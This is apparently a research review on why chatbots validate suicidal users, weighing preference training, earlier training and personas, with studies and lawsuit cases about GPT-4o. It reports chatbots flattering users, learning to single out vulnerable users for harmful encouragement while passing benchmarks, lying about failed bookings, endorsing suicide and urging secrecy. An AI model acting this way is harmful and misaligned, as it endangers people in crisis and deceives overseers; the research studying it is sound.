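Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since measured the raters' preference again in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They object that earlier work often counted all agreement as sycophancy, although a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. They used an AI grader to judge how agreeable each reply was and whether agreement was appropriate. The grader matched the majority of human labels in about 92 percent of cases.

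The team measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies from different models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries. In all three, the most common result was that both replies were equally agreeable.

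Optimisation can enlarge even small gaps like these. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF's raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59 percent of the time. If a reward model learned exactly that preference and applied it to every agreeing reply, an agreement rate of 40 percent would rise to 49 percent at β = 1 and to 66 percent at β = 3. With Community Alignment's preference, the rate would reach only 42 and 47 percent. The calculation is rough because it treats all agreement alike, but it suggests that the choice of raters matters a great deal.

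When raters prefer agreement matters more for self-harm than how strongly they prefer it on average. The preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance when the user had stated a correct fact. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. Higher stakes increased the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena but reduced it in HH-RLHF. The category closest to "everyone would be better off without me" is probably unsupported claims that users make about themselves, where Community Alignment's annotators preferred the less agreeable reply by 7.7 points. The samples from the other two datasets had too few such comparisons for the team to report a figure, so they provide almost no evidence of how raters react to a user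 who feels worthless.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that chatbots learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement. They add that a dataset full of users who are right could still teach a model the broader lesson that agreeing is rewarded.

Preference training may increase sycophantic agreement even without biased raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO more than doubled the rate of such agreement in the 7-billion-parameter version of *OLMo 3*, an openly documented family of models. For much of the DPO data, the developers marked replies from a large model as preferred and replies from a much smaller one as rejected, without having anyone judge which reply was better. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training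 only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Perhaps the chatbot picked up the larger model's agreeableness along with its competence.

AI judges can also introduce a preference for agreement. The Meta team trained a small Llama model against judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with instructions that played down the same values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to raise the rate, and randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. A company that replaced its human raters with an AI judge could therefore still reward a chatbot for validating despair, if it told the judge to emphasise support without saying what support should look like.

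### When users rate their own conversations

Most of this evidence concerns paid raters or volunteers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, since that person is likely to hold the belief expressed in the message. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button works this way, so a user who writes that life is pointless can also rate the reply.

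Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what training on such grades could do. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already received safety training and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another model that played the users. In the setting most relevant here, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs, steal or become violent, and they approved of replies that supported them. At first the chatbot almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging the users and sometimes advising them on how to go ahead.

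Since it's unrealistic to assume that all users reward encouragement, the researchers then made only some of them do so. The background text described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2 percent of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to identify them from the background text and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that the chatbot also learned to do this when the text didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

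Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem, as the chatbot trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to prevent the harmful replies. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with a second model helped more. In a different setting, where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, the filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead.

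The study is now two years old and used small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It involved no real users, and the researchers concede that their simulated feedback isn't representative of how people rate replies. The study is best read as showing that this kind of reward can undo safety training for a minority of users without lowering a chatbot's average score. The simulation can't show how many real users in crisis would reward a harmful reply.

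In a later experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions from real users, who often leave them as they end a conversation. The share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Training on real users' approval can therefore teach a chatbot a habit that nobody wanted, although saying goodbye too often is very different from manipulating vulnerable people.

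Williams and colleagues also explain why ordinary raters pose less of this danger. A chatbot usually has no information about the contractor who will judge its reply, so it can only learn what pleases contractors on average. It could learn to treat vulnerable people differently only if it had some information about the people giving the feedback.

### The April 2025 update

The best-documented real case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Several families describe something close to this reinforcement of negative emotions.

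OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, a longer post-mortem published on May 2, said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift.

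In the worked example, this would mean the main reward had been penalising agreement and the new signal offset part of the penalty. The same click data might have done little harm with a smaller weight. OpenAI has not published the weights or the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't check how much the clicks contributed. The update also changed memory, which OpenAI has linked to worse sycophancy in some cases.

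OpenAI's automated tests of the new model's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training, thumbs-up clicks and users' preferences between replies, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no release check for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

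OpenAI also says that its safety tests cover high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and the update evidently passed them. A model can answer a direct question about suicide properly and still reinforce someone's hopelessness over the course of a conversation. Tests made up of direct questions won't necessarily detect this.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It patched the system prompt and then began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to block one. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback, which would still allow it to train on user ratings. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that fully solving the problem would require bigger changes to how companies develop and train their models.

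The episode is unusual evidence because a company identified a reward signal as a likely cause of sycophancy in a product with 500 million weekly users. It supports the claim that changes to training can make a chatbot noticeably more agreeable within a single release. Because so much changed at once, it can't show that approval ratings alone are enough to cause that change.

### Testing the view against the cases

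Adam Raine died on April 11, before the April update shipped. Sophie Rottenberg's death and Michael Lines's attempt also came before it, while Alice Carrier, Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking died more than two months after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The update may have influenced people who used ChatGPT during those few days in April, but none of these six received their last messages from the updated version.

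An older preference for agreement could still have shaped GPT-4o's replies to Raine. OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how it teaches its models in general, while the post-mortem presents the reward signal based on those clicks as an addition made in April. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but it hasn't explained how. The post-mortem also says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said they'd had incredible conversations with ChatGPT, so the trouble had started before the April update. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable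 left it validating user delusions* attributes the trouble to a push for engagement, which would make it the result of a product decision as well as of training.

The view also has to account for companies' use of preference training to teach refusals and crisis referrals. A reward built on the ratings that OpenAI collected from clinicians would discourage chatbots from validating despair. The reward model for Claude 2 already combined human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the damage came from adding a bad reward to a chatbot whose earlier safety training had worked. OpenAI, in explaining the April failure, likewise said that its main reward had been keeping sycophancy down. If preference training removes more harmful replies than it adds, it protects people in crisis overall, even if it also makes chatbots somewhat too agreeable.

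Preference training could easily make a chatbot much safer by one measure and worse by another. In an invented example, a chatbot that has not yet had this training answers a message of despair with sound advice 60 percent of the time, gentle validation of the despair 36 percent of the time, and open encouragement of suicide 4 percent of the time. Raters are horrified by the encouragement, so it gets a reward of −5. They slightly prefer the validation to the advice because it seems kinder, so validation gets 0.5 and advice gets 0. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, with β = 1, training would cut open encouragement from 4 percent to about 0.02 percent but raise gentle validation from 36 percent to about 50 percent.

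A chatbot trained like this would refuse to help someone die and then agree that their situation was hopeless. That resembles GPT-4o's mixture of refusal and agreement in Carrier's last two days, but not the false promise to Enneking about the police or ChatGPT's request that Raine not leave in view what he wanted someone to find. Neither of those replies simply agreed with the user. Someone who attributes those two replies to a reward for approval would have to show that raters liked something else about them, such as intimacy or a reassuring tone, which the experiments on agreement didn't measure.

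The invented example is also based on the assumption that the chatbot validated despair 36 percent of the time before any rater saw its replies. If the real figure is high, much of the responsibility lies with earlier training. Researchers can estimate that figure by comparing copies of a model saved at different stages of training, as Yang and colleagues and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) have done.

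## The view that pretraining and instruction tuning are responsible

Preference training can make a reply more or less likely, but the model must already be able to write it. A rival explanation attributes the self-harm incidents mainly to that earlier ability. On this account, the chatbot learned to console, agree and play along before preference training began, from its pretraining text and the examples it imitated in supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning).

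### What a model learns before anyone rates it

Much pretraining text comes from the internet, where people write about wanting to die and strangers reply with urgent advice or agreement. It also includes love letters, song lyrics, and role-play in which one character welcomes another's death. A base model gets better at predicting text by learning all of these patterns. When ChatGPT exchanged "I love you" with Zane Shamblin, or answered Adam Raine's plan with what his family's lawyers call literary appreciation, it was writing in styles that people had used long before raters began judging chatbot responses.

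Fine-tuning narrows this range. In most of the example replies, the assistant is polite, warm and quick to help, and it probably seldom sets the request aside to ask how the user is. A model that imitates these replies will tend to accept the user's premise and do the task. That fits what the psychologist Ursula Whiteside saw in Sophie Rottenberg's log, where the chatbot responded to each request but not to the state of mind behind it.

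A precedent in internet text explains little by itself, because the internet has one for nearly any reply, including good ones. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's training text, and the researchers who have traced sycophancy through open training data looked for agreement, not for writing about suicide. But the explanation can be tested, because if earlier training is responsible, a model should be about as sycophantic before preference training as after it.

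### An early disagreement

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with prompts in which a user describes themselves, states an opinion and asks a question about it. Large base models already tended to side with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The team wasn't surprised, because people on discussion sites often talk to others who share their views. A year later the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no such tendency. Only some of the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, by Jiarui Yao and colleagues, recounts this dispute and adds a third result, that the larger base versions of Google's PaLM were sycophantic and instruction tuning made them more so. These results could all be correct,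 because the researchers tested different companies' models, trained on different text.

### Three model families, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using the versions released from each training stage of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They ran three tests on every version.

In the rebuttal test, the model answers mathematical and medical questions, then faces increasingly forceful rebuttals, from a simple objection to one that cites sources. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. The opinion test is the one Perez's team devised. A score of 50 percent would mean that the model sides with the user as often as against them. The social test uses requests for advice, posts by people a Reddit forum judged in the wrong, and statements with questionable assumptions. It measures how often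 the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
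| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT copy scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained copy. Preference training raised the score in four of them by an average of 4.2 points, but decreases in others nearly cancelled these increases, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary and inconsistent role.

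The 92 percent figure sometimes understates preference training's role, because the scores don't start at zero. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training. SFT contributed 12.7 of those points and preference training 7.2, or more than a third. OLMo 3's largest increase on the same test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from a further round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. It isn't obvious why this should make a model agree more with people's opinions, and neither explanation predicts it.

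The social test is the closest of the three to the conversations in the lawsuits. SFT raised its scores by 27 to 35 points, while preference training never changed them by more than four. Validation and avoidance of direct guidance rose sharply at SFT in every model family, but the base models already often accepted the user's framing. That tendency might extend to a user's statement that everyone would be better off without them.

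A high social score isn't always a fault, though. A good reply to someone in despair acknowledges their feelings, and a measure of validation counts that as sycophancy. Part of the jump at SFT may also have occurred only because the model had learned to address a person at all. Yang's team scored only the base models' coherent replies, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Where the training data lean

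The same researchers tried to find out which data taught the models to agree with users. They gave each finished model 450 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to choose between two options. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, once with the agreeing choice filled in and once with the other. The average difference between the two recordings is a "direction" inside the model that corresponds to agreement.

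To check that this direction affected the models' answers, the researchers added it to each model's activity while the model answered 20 new prompts containing misguided beliefs. An AI judge's sycophancy ratings rose from 23 to about 50 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but barely changed for OLMo 3. The researchers then measured how far samples of each model's training data pointed in this direction.

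SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, with SFT data higher for Tülu 3, preference data higher for OLMo 3, and no difference for SmolLM3. But SFT supplied 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. Many of these involved personas. They tended to contain named individuals and words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure cheerfulness. Pretraining text scored lowest in all three families, which supports blaming the example replies more than the internet. However, a measure built from replies to users may miss what models learn from web pages, which aren't replies.

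Counting examples is also a weak way to compare the two stages. Preference training works on the difference between two replies, so the model learns nothing about warmth from a pair in which both are equally warm. In all three families, the preferred replies scored higher on the agreement direction than the rejected ones, so preference training was pushing towards agreement even where the benchmarks showed little change. Yang and colleagues report this difference but think it matters less than the greater volume of SFT data. Their measurements can't show which matters more, because they never retrained the model with either kind of data removed.

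### Deference and capitulation

The word "sycophancy" may cover two habits that a model picks up at different times. In deference, the model shifts its answer towards a claim in the prompt. In capitulation, it gives up an answer it has already stated because the user objects. Yao and colleagues tested both in 13 model versions from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it.

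To measure deference, they put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability that the model gave each option. They compared two quantities on a logarithmic scale: the lead, which is how strongly the model originally preferred its own answer to the suggested one, and the push, which is how much the suggestion reduced that lead. A lead of 2 makes the model's own answer about 7.4 times as likely as the suggested one. A push of 1.5 reduces that to about 1.6 times, so the answer stays the same. If the lead had been only 1, the same push would have changed the answer.

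Every base model already deferred to speakers, and gave more weight to some than to others. A professor in the subject influenced them more than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Later training widened these differences but seldom reversed them. The team made ten such comparisons for each base model and its released descendants on four sets of questions, and in 196 of 200 cases the same speaker had more influence before and after the later training.

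Some of this deference comes simply from the option being mentioned. A prompt that only mentioned an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of the professor's endorsement. A base model is more likely to write B when B is already in its prompt, much as it is more likely to produce despairing text after a page of it.

The results for capitulation were different. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the team could test this way mostly kept their answers, especially those they had held firmly. All the later versions trained from these three gave up correct answers more often. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 percent of the firmest fifth.

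The models already tended to capitulate after SFT. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the SFT version capitulated most, and preference training reduced the tendency. In the OLMo 2 lineage, the SFT version capitulated least, and the tendency increased with preference training and again in the final release. The team couldn't test the OLMo 2 base model this way.

Objections were even more effective when they named another answer. The post-trained models adopted the user's alternative in 61 to 100 percent of cases, and most did so nearly as often when they had been confident in their original answer. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give way less often when it had been more confident. If models give way in the same manner when someone rejects a suggestion to seek help, they could have learned to do so from SFT, without any rater preferring agreement.

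### A much larger survey

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 copies of models from 30 lineages, 504 of them saved partway through pretraining. They used short accounts of moral situations instead of trivia. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict, "wrong" in half the trials and "acceptable" in the other half, and then had the user disagree. They compared the model's response with its response to a neutral remark, since a model may reverse its verdict without any pressure.

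In most lineages, both deference and capitulation were present before any post-training, but when they appeared varied widely. In OLMo 3, the extra chance that an opposing opinion would overturn a verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after the developers added instruction-style data towards the end of pretraining. One version of K2-Horizon yielded from its earliest available checkpoint. Apertus, a Swiss model, yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, although its pretraining text also included instruction-style material. The typical change between the base model and the final release was 11 points, an increase in some lineages and a decrease in others.

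These results favour earlier training as the source of the average tendency, but later training mattered much more for which questions a model yields on. The researchers measured how well an earlier copy's pattern of yielding across questions predicted the released model's, beyond what its answers without pressure could predict, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (a perfect match). For six released models, the base copy scored at most 0.15, while the copy saved after preference training scored between 0.85 and 0.98. SFT had usually set part of the pattern before preference training.

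Two models trained from the same Llama base show how much this can matter. In the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversed verdict from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes 3, but only from 49 to 60 percent in Meta's own chat model. A model's average tendency to yield can therefore come from pretraining, while the particular situations in which it yields most easily can come from later training. Someone in crisis is at greater risk if those situations include a user expressing despair.

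### Experiments that put the change later

Two other studies give later training a larger role, though they disagree with Yang's team less than their conclusions suggest. For *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a wrong suggestion from the user, an irrelevant fact, or an invented earlier answer by the model. In four of five model families, the base model switched to the wrong answer at most 4 percent as many times as the finished model. The researchers conclude that "alignment tuning" largely shapes this weakness.

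They use "alignment tuning" to mean everything done after pretraining, including SFT. In OLMo 2, the one family they followed through each stage, a cue overturned 5.3 percent of known answers in the base model and 57.7 percent after SFT, the largest change at any stage. This evidence supports instruction tuning as the source and counts against pretraining.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Camila Blank and colleagues, makes the stronger case for the preference stage. The team asked OLMo 3 a thousand factual questions and challenged its correct answers with short objections. The model abandoned 12 percent of those answers after SFT and 32 percent after DPO. Half of the DPO data paired preferred replies from a large model with rejected replies from a small one, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged.

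If one source model gives in much more often than the other, DPO can teach the trained model to give in, even through text about other subjects, because giving in is part of what distinguishes the two sources. The researchers reasoned that the strength of this effect should depend on the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates of giving in. Across 15 pairs of source models, this log ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in how sycophantic the trained model became.

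They then swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones. After training on the swapped pairs, OLMo 3 abandoned only 0.6 percent of its answers, compared with 35 percent with the original labels. Training it to imitate the preferred replies, as in SFT, produced less than half of the increase that DPO did. This is better causal evidence than a comparison of released copies, because the researchers kept the starting model fixed and changed one thing at a time.

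However, this evidence fits poorly with the claim that people's tastes are to blame. Nobody had judged the pairs of replies, and the preferred replies contained no more agreement than the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the preferred one just 10.6 percent of the time. Even removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't solve the problem, so a developer who searched the data for flattery would probably have found nothing wrong. DPO passed on a habit that the large model had acquired in its earlier training.

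### Why the results disagree

Yang's and Blank's teams both tested OLMo 3 before and after DPO. The rate at which the model yielded to pushback rose from 60.5 to 63.8 percent in Yang's tests and from 12 to 32 percent in Blank's, probably because the teams pushed with different force. Yang's rebuttals escalated to justifications and citations, which already overturned three in five correct answers after SFT. Blank's challenges were single sentences, such as "Are you sure?", which left much more room for an increase. DPO may have made the model more willing to yield to a bare objection without making it much more willing to yield to an argument.

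The results depend as much on the model as on the test. Yang's, Yao's and Blank's teams all found that preference training made Tülu 3 slightly or clearly less likely to give way under pushback, and made an OLMo model more likely to. In Huang and Cai's survey, post-training as a whole made one version of OLMo 3 less likely to give way and another more likely. The developers of Tülu 3 had an AI judge choose between replies from many models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those replies with pairs from one large and one small model, the rate at which Tülu 3 gave way more than doubled instead of falling. So it makes little sense to ask what preference training does without asking how the developer built the pairs.

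Results for base models vary even more. They gave up 59 to 78 percent of correct answers in Yang's rebuttal test, but mostly kept them in Yao's. The two tests differed in the strength of their rebuttals and in answer format, since Yang's used free-form answers and Yao's required a single letter. Huang and Cai supplied the first verdict, and a model may abandon an answer that someone else wrote for it more easily than one it would have given anyway. A base model also has no settled role as an assistant. It continues a transcript, and transcripts of arguments can end with either side conceding.

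Counting changed answers can also mislead. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models much more confident in their answers, increasing the top answer's lead by a factor of roughly two to twenty. A finished model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight. This explains some of the conflict in the literature, but not Gupta and colleagues' finding that base models rarely change their answers. The two teams tested several of the same models with similar suggestions and got opposite patterns. Differences in prompt wording may explain this, though neither team has shown that.

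In an additional experiment, Sharma and colleagues found that a single reinforcement learning run on a 52-billion-parameter model increased biased feedback and deference to wrong suggestions, but had no clear effect on how often the model repeated a user's mistake.

### How well the view survives the objections

Most of these models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and commercial chatbots are probably far larger. There is some evidence that the findings hold in larger models. Yao's team repeated its single-turn tests on versions of Llama and Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters and found similar pushes. Huang and Cai found that the weak spots of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 matched those of its own preference-trained copy far better than those of another model from the same base. Outside researchers can't run these comparisons on GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released copies from earlier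 stages of the model's training.

A more serious objection is that human preferences may already have influenced the SFT data. Much of the SFT data in Yang's three families came from large commercial models that had already gone through preference training. If those models had learned to please raters, models trained on their replies would learn the same habit, and it would seem to originate at SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. As a first check, they scored a public dataset of human preferences and found that it pointed less towards agreement than their SFT or preference data did. This is only weak reassurance, because one dataset of human choices is little evidence of what models write after preference training.

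The problem may start in pretraining. Gupta's team found a highly suggestible base model only in the Qwen family, whose developers had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. The researchers mention this as a possible reason but couldn't test it. OpenAI also uses example replies written by existing models, so the two explanations could be just as hard to separate for ChatGPT.

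Earlier training also doesn't easily explain sudden changes such as GPT-4o's flattering update of April 2025. A habit acquired in pretraining can't by itself explain why one version flatters more than the version before it. It could explain why the model already had some tendency to flatter, and Shapira and colleagues' account of RLHF requires only that there be such a tendency to amplify. OpenAI hasn't said whether it also changed the example replies for that update, so instruction tuning may also have contributed.

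### The missing comparison for suicide prompts

None of the benchmarks in these studies measures how a model replies to someone who wants to die. A search found no study that gave suicide prompts to a base model, its SFT copy and its preference-trained copy. The closest was *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), which compared four versions of a very small model (350 million parameters): the base model, one with SFT, one with DPO, and one with both. The researchers picked its 50 safety prompts by searching for the words "kill", "murder" and "rape", not for messages from people at risk of suicide.

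Tests that do use such messages usually compare finished products. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested three OpenAI models and Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, with prompts about suicide and self-harm. It classed 12 percent of GPT-5's replies as harmful, 44 percent of GPT-5.1's, 29 percent of GPT-5.2's and 0.4 percent of Ash's. Successive models from one company can evidently differ a great deal on this subject, but the figures don't show which stage of training caused the difference.

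Results from trivia and moral puzzles may not apply to conversations about suicide, because developers treat suicide as a special case. SFT can use the ideal replies that OpenAI's clinicians wrote, and preference training can use their ratings, so either stage could make a model safer about suicide while making it more agreeable about everything else. Yang's averages would not show such a difference. Huang and Cai found that models from the same base can give in to users on very different questions, so the difference may be easy to miss.

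## The view that prompts, personas, memory and long conversations are responsible

A third explanation attributes the harmful replies to the other text that a model receives along with the user's message: the system prompt, any persona, remembered facts and the conversation so far. Two people can send the same despairing message to the same model and get very different answers. Some of the difference is chance, because chatbots choose their words partly at random, but the rest must come from this other text.

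In symbols, a chatbot's reply depends on

P(reply | parameters, system prompt, memory, earlier messages, latest message)

which means the probability of a particular reply, given everything listed after the bar. Training sets only the parameters. The studies of training stages changed the parameters and tried to keep the rest constant. To test the third explanation, researchers have to keep the parameters fixed and change something else on the list.

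### System prompts

In late April 2025, Willison published a comparison of two ChatGPT system prompts that an outsider had extracted, one from before OpenAI's emergency patch and one from after. The older prompt instructed GPT-4o to adapt to the user's preferences as the conversation went on and to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The newer one's instructions were to be warm but honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

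Matching a user's tone is harmless when they are planning a holiday, but a chatbot that matches the tone of someone who writes that they are tired of living will sound resigned. GPT-4o's remark to Alice Carrier that "maybe this is just the end" sounds resigned, although she received it long after OpenAI had replaced the wording.

The instruction doesn't explain the April flattery well. Willison later added that OpenAI had said the phrase wasn't the cause, and that other observers believed it had been in the prompt for much longer. If the observers are right, the phrase can't explain a sudden change, but GPT-4o may have had it in its prompt during some of the earlier conversations in the lawsuits, including Adam Raine's. A search found no controlled test of the wording on messages about suicide, so its effect on those conversations is unknown.

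There is better evidence that system prompts in general can change a model's behaviour drastically. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) put harmful questions to three open models (Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3). Without special instructions, the models gave harmful answers 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time. When a system prompt assigned them a harmful character, the rate rose to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent, even though their parameters were the same. But these prompts were written to elicit harmful answers, and a company's instruction to be friendly should have a much smaller effect.

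### Personas and drift

Lu and colleagues also wanted to know how firmly a model keeps to its trained character as a helpful assistant when nobody asks it to play anyone else. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its internal activity while it answered a fixed set of questions in each role. They then subtracted the average activity across the roles from the average when the model answered as itself, and called the resulting direction in the model's activity the Assistant Axis. The higher the activity is on this axis, the more it resembles the model's ordinary assistant behaviour rather than the other roles.

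Pushing the models far towards the low end often made them write in a mystical, theatrical style. Michael Lines's lawyers describe a chatbot that wrote similarly, answering his wish to "come home" to God with "Then come." The resemblance is only suggestive, because nobody outside OpenAI can measure GPT-4o's internal activity at the time.

The team next had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to the assistant character when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Drift made harmful answers more likely but didn't guarantee them. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant character, but models playing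 the demon gave more harmful answers.

One of their case studies resembles the lawsuits. A simulated user grew attached to Llama 3.3, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else, and finally wrote about leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea, telling the user, "You're leaving behind the pain, the suffering, and the heartache." The researchers then reran the conversation with the same user messages, but whenever the model's position on the axis fell below a set minimum, their software raised it to that minimum. This time Llama suggested that the user also seek out other people, and it treated the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

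In a second conversation, Qwen told a user who was cutting off all human contact, "I will be with you forever." With the floor in place, it still offered comfort but encouraged contact with people. The first reply resembles ChatGPT's offer to Raine to keep things "just here, just us", which agreement alone didn't explain well. A model that has slipped into the role of a devoted companion might make such an offer even if the user hadn't asked for secrecy.

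These are replay tests, in which researchers rerun a recorded conversation with one component changed. They are good evidence that the models' departure from the assistant character contributed to the bad replies, because the training and the user's words stayed the same. They are weaker evidence of what caused the departure, because the researchers intervened inside the model and didn't change the prompt or the conversation history. The users were also simulated, with messages fixed in advance, so they kept withdrawing from other people even after getting better advice.

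Companion apps give their chatbots a persona. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these chatbots with general ones. The team, mostly from a Singaporean government agency, invented six users aged 13 to 68 and wrote two versions of each, one thinking about suicide and one planning it. A language model played these users in 960 conversations of 20 turns with the public versions of eight chatbots. Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the replies.

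Three of the eight were Character.AI characters that ran on the same default model, so they differed in persona but not in model. The table gives the average number of harmful behaviours per conversation.

| Character | User's stage | Shaming the user | Validating harmful beliefs | All nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully Cheerleader | Thinking | 4.60 | 1.35 | 14.8 |
| Best Friend | Thinking | 0.02 | 1.93 | 10.6 |
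| Therapist | Thinking | 0.95 | 3.62 | 12.2 |
| Bully Cheerleader | Planning | 1.22 | 2.17 | 19.7 |
| Best Friend | Planning | 0.02 | 4.28 | 21.2 |
| Therapist | Planning | 0.13 | 2.32 | 17.9 |

The persona strongly affected the kind of harm but had much less effect on the amount. The bully shamed users who were thinking about suicide, and the best friend almost never did. But once users began to plan, the best friend validated their harmful beliefs about twice as often as the bully and showed slightly more harmful behaviour in total. At least five harmful behaviours appeared in 85 percent of the best friend's conversations, 87 percent of the bully's and 93 percent of the therapist's.

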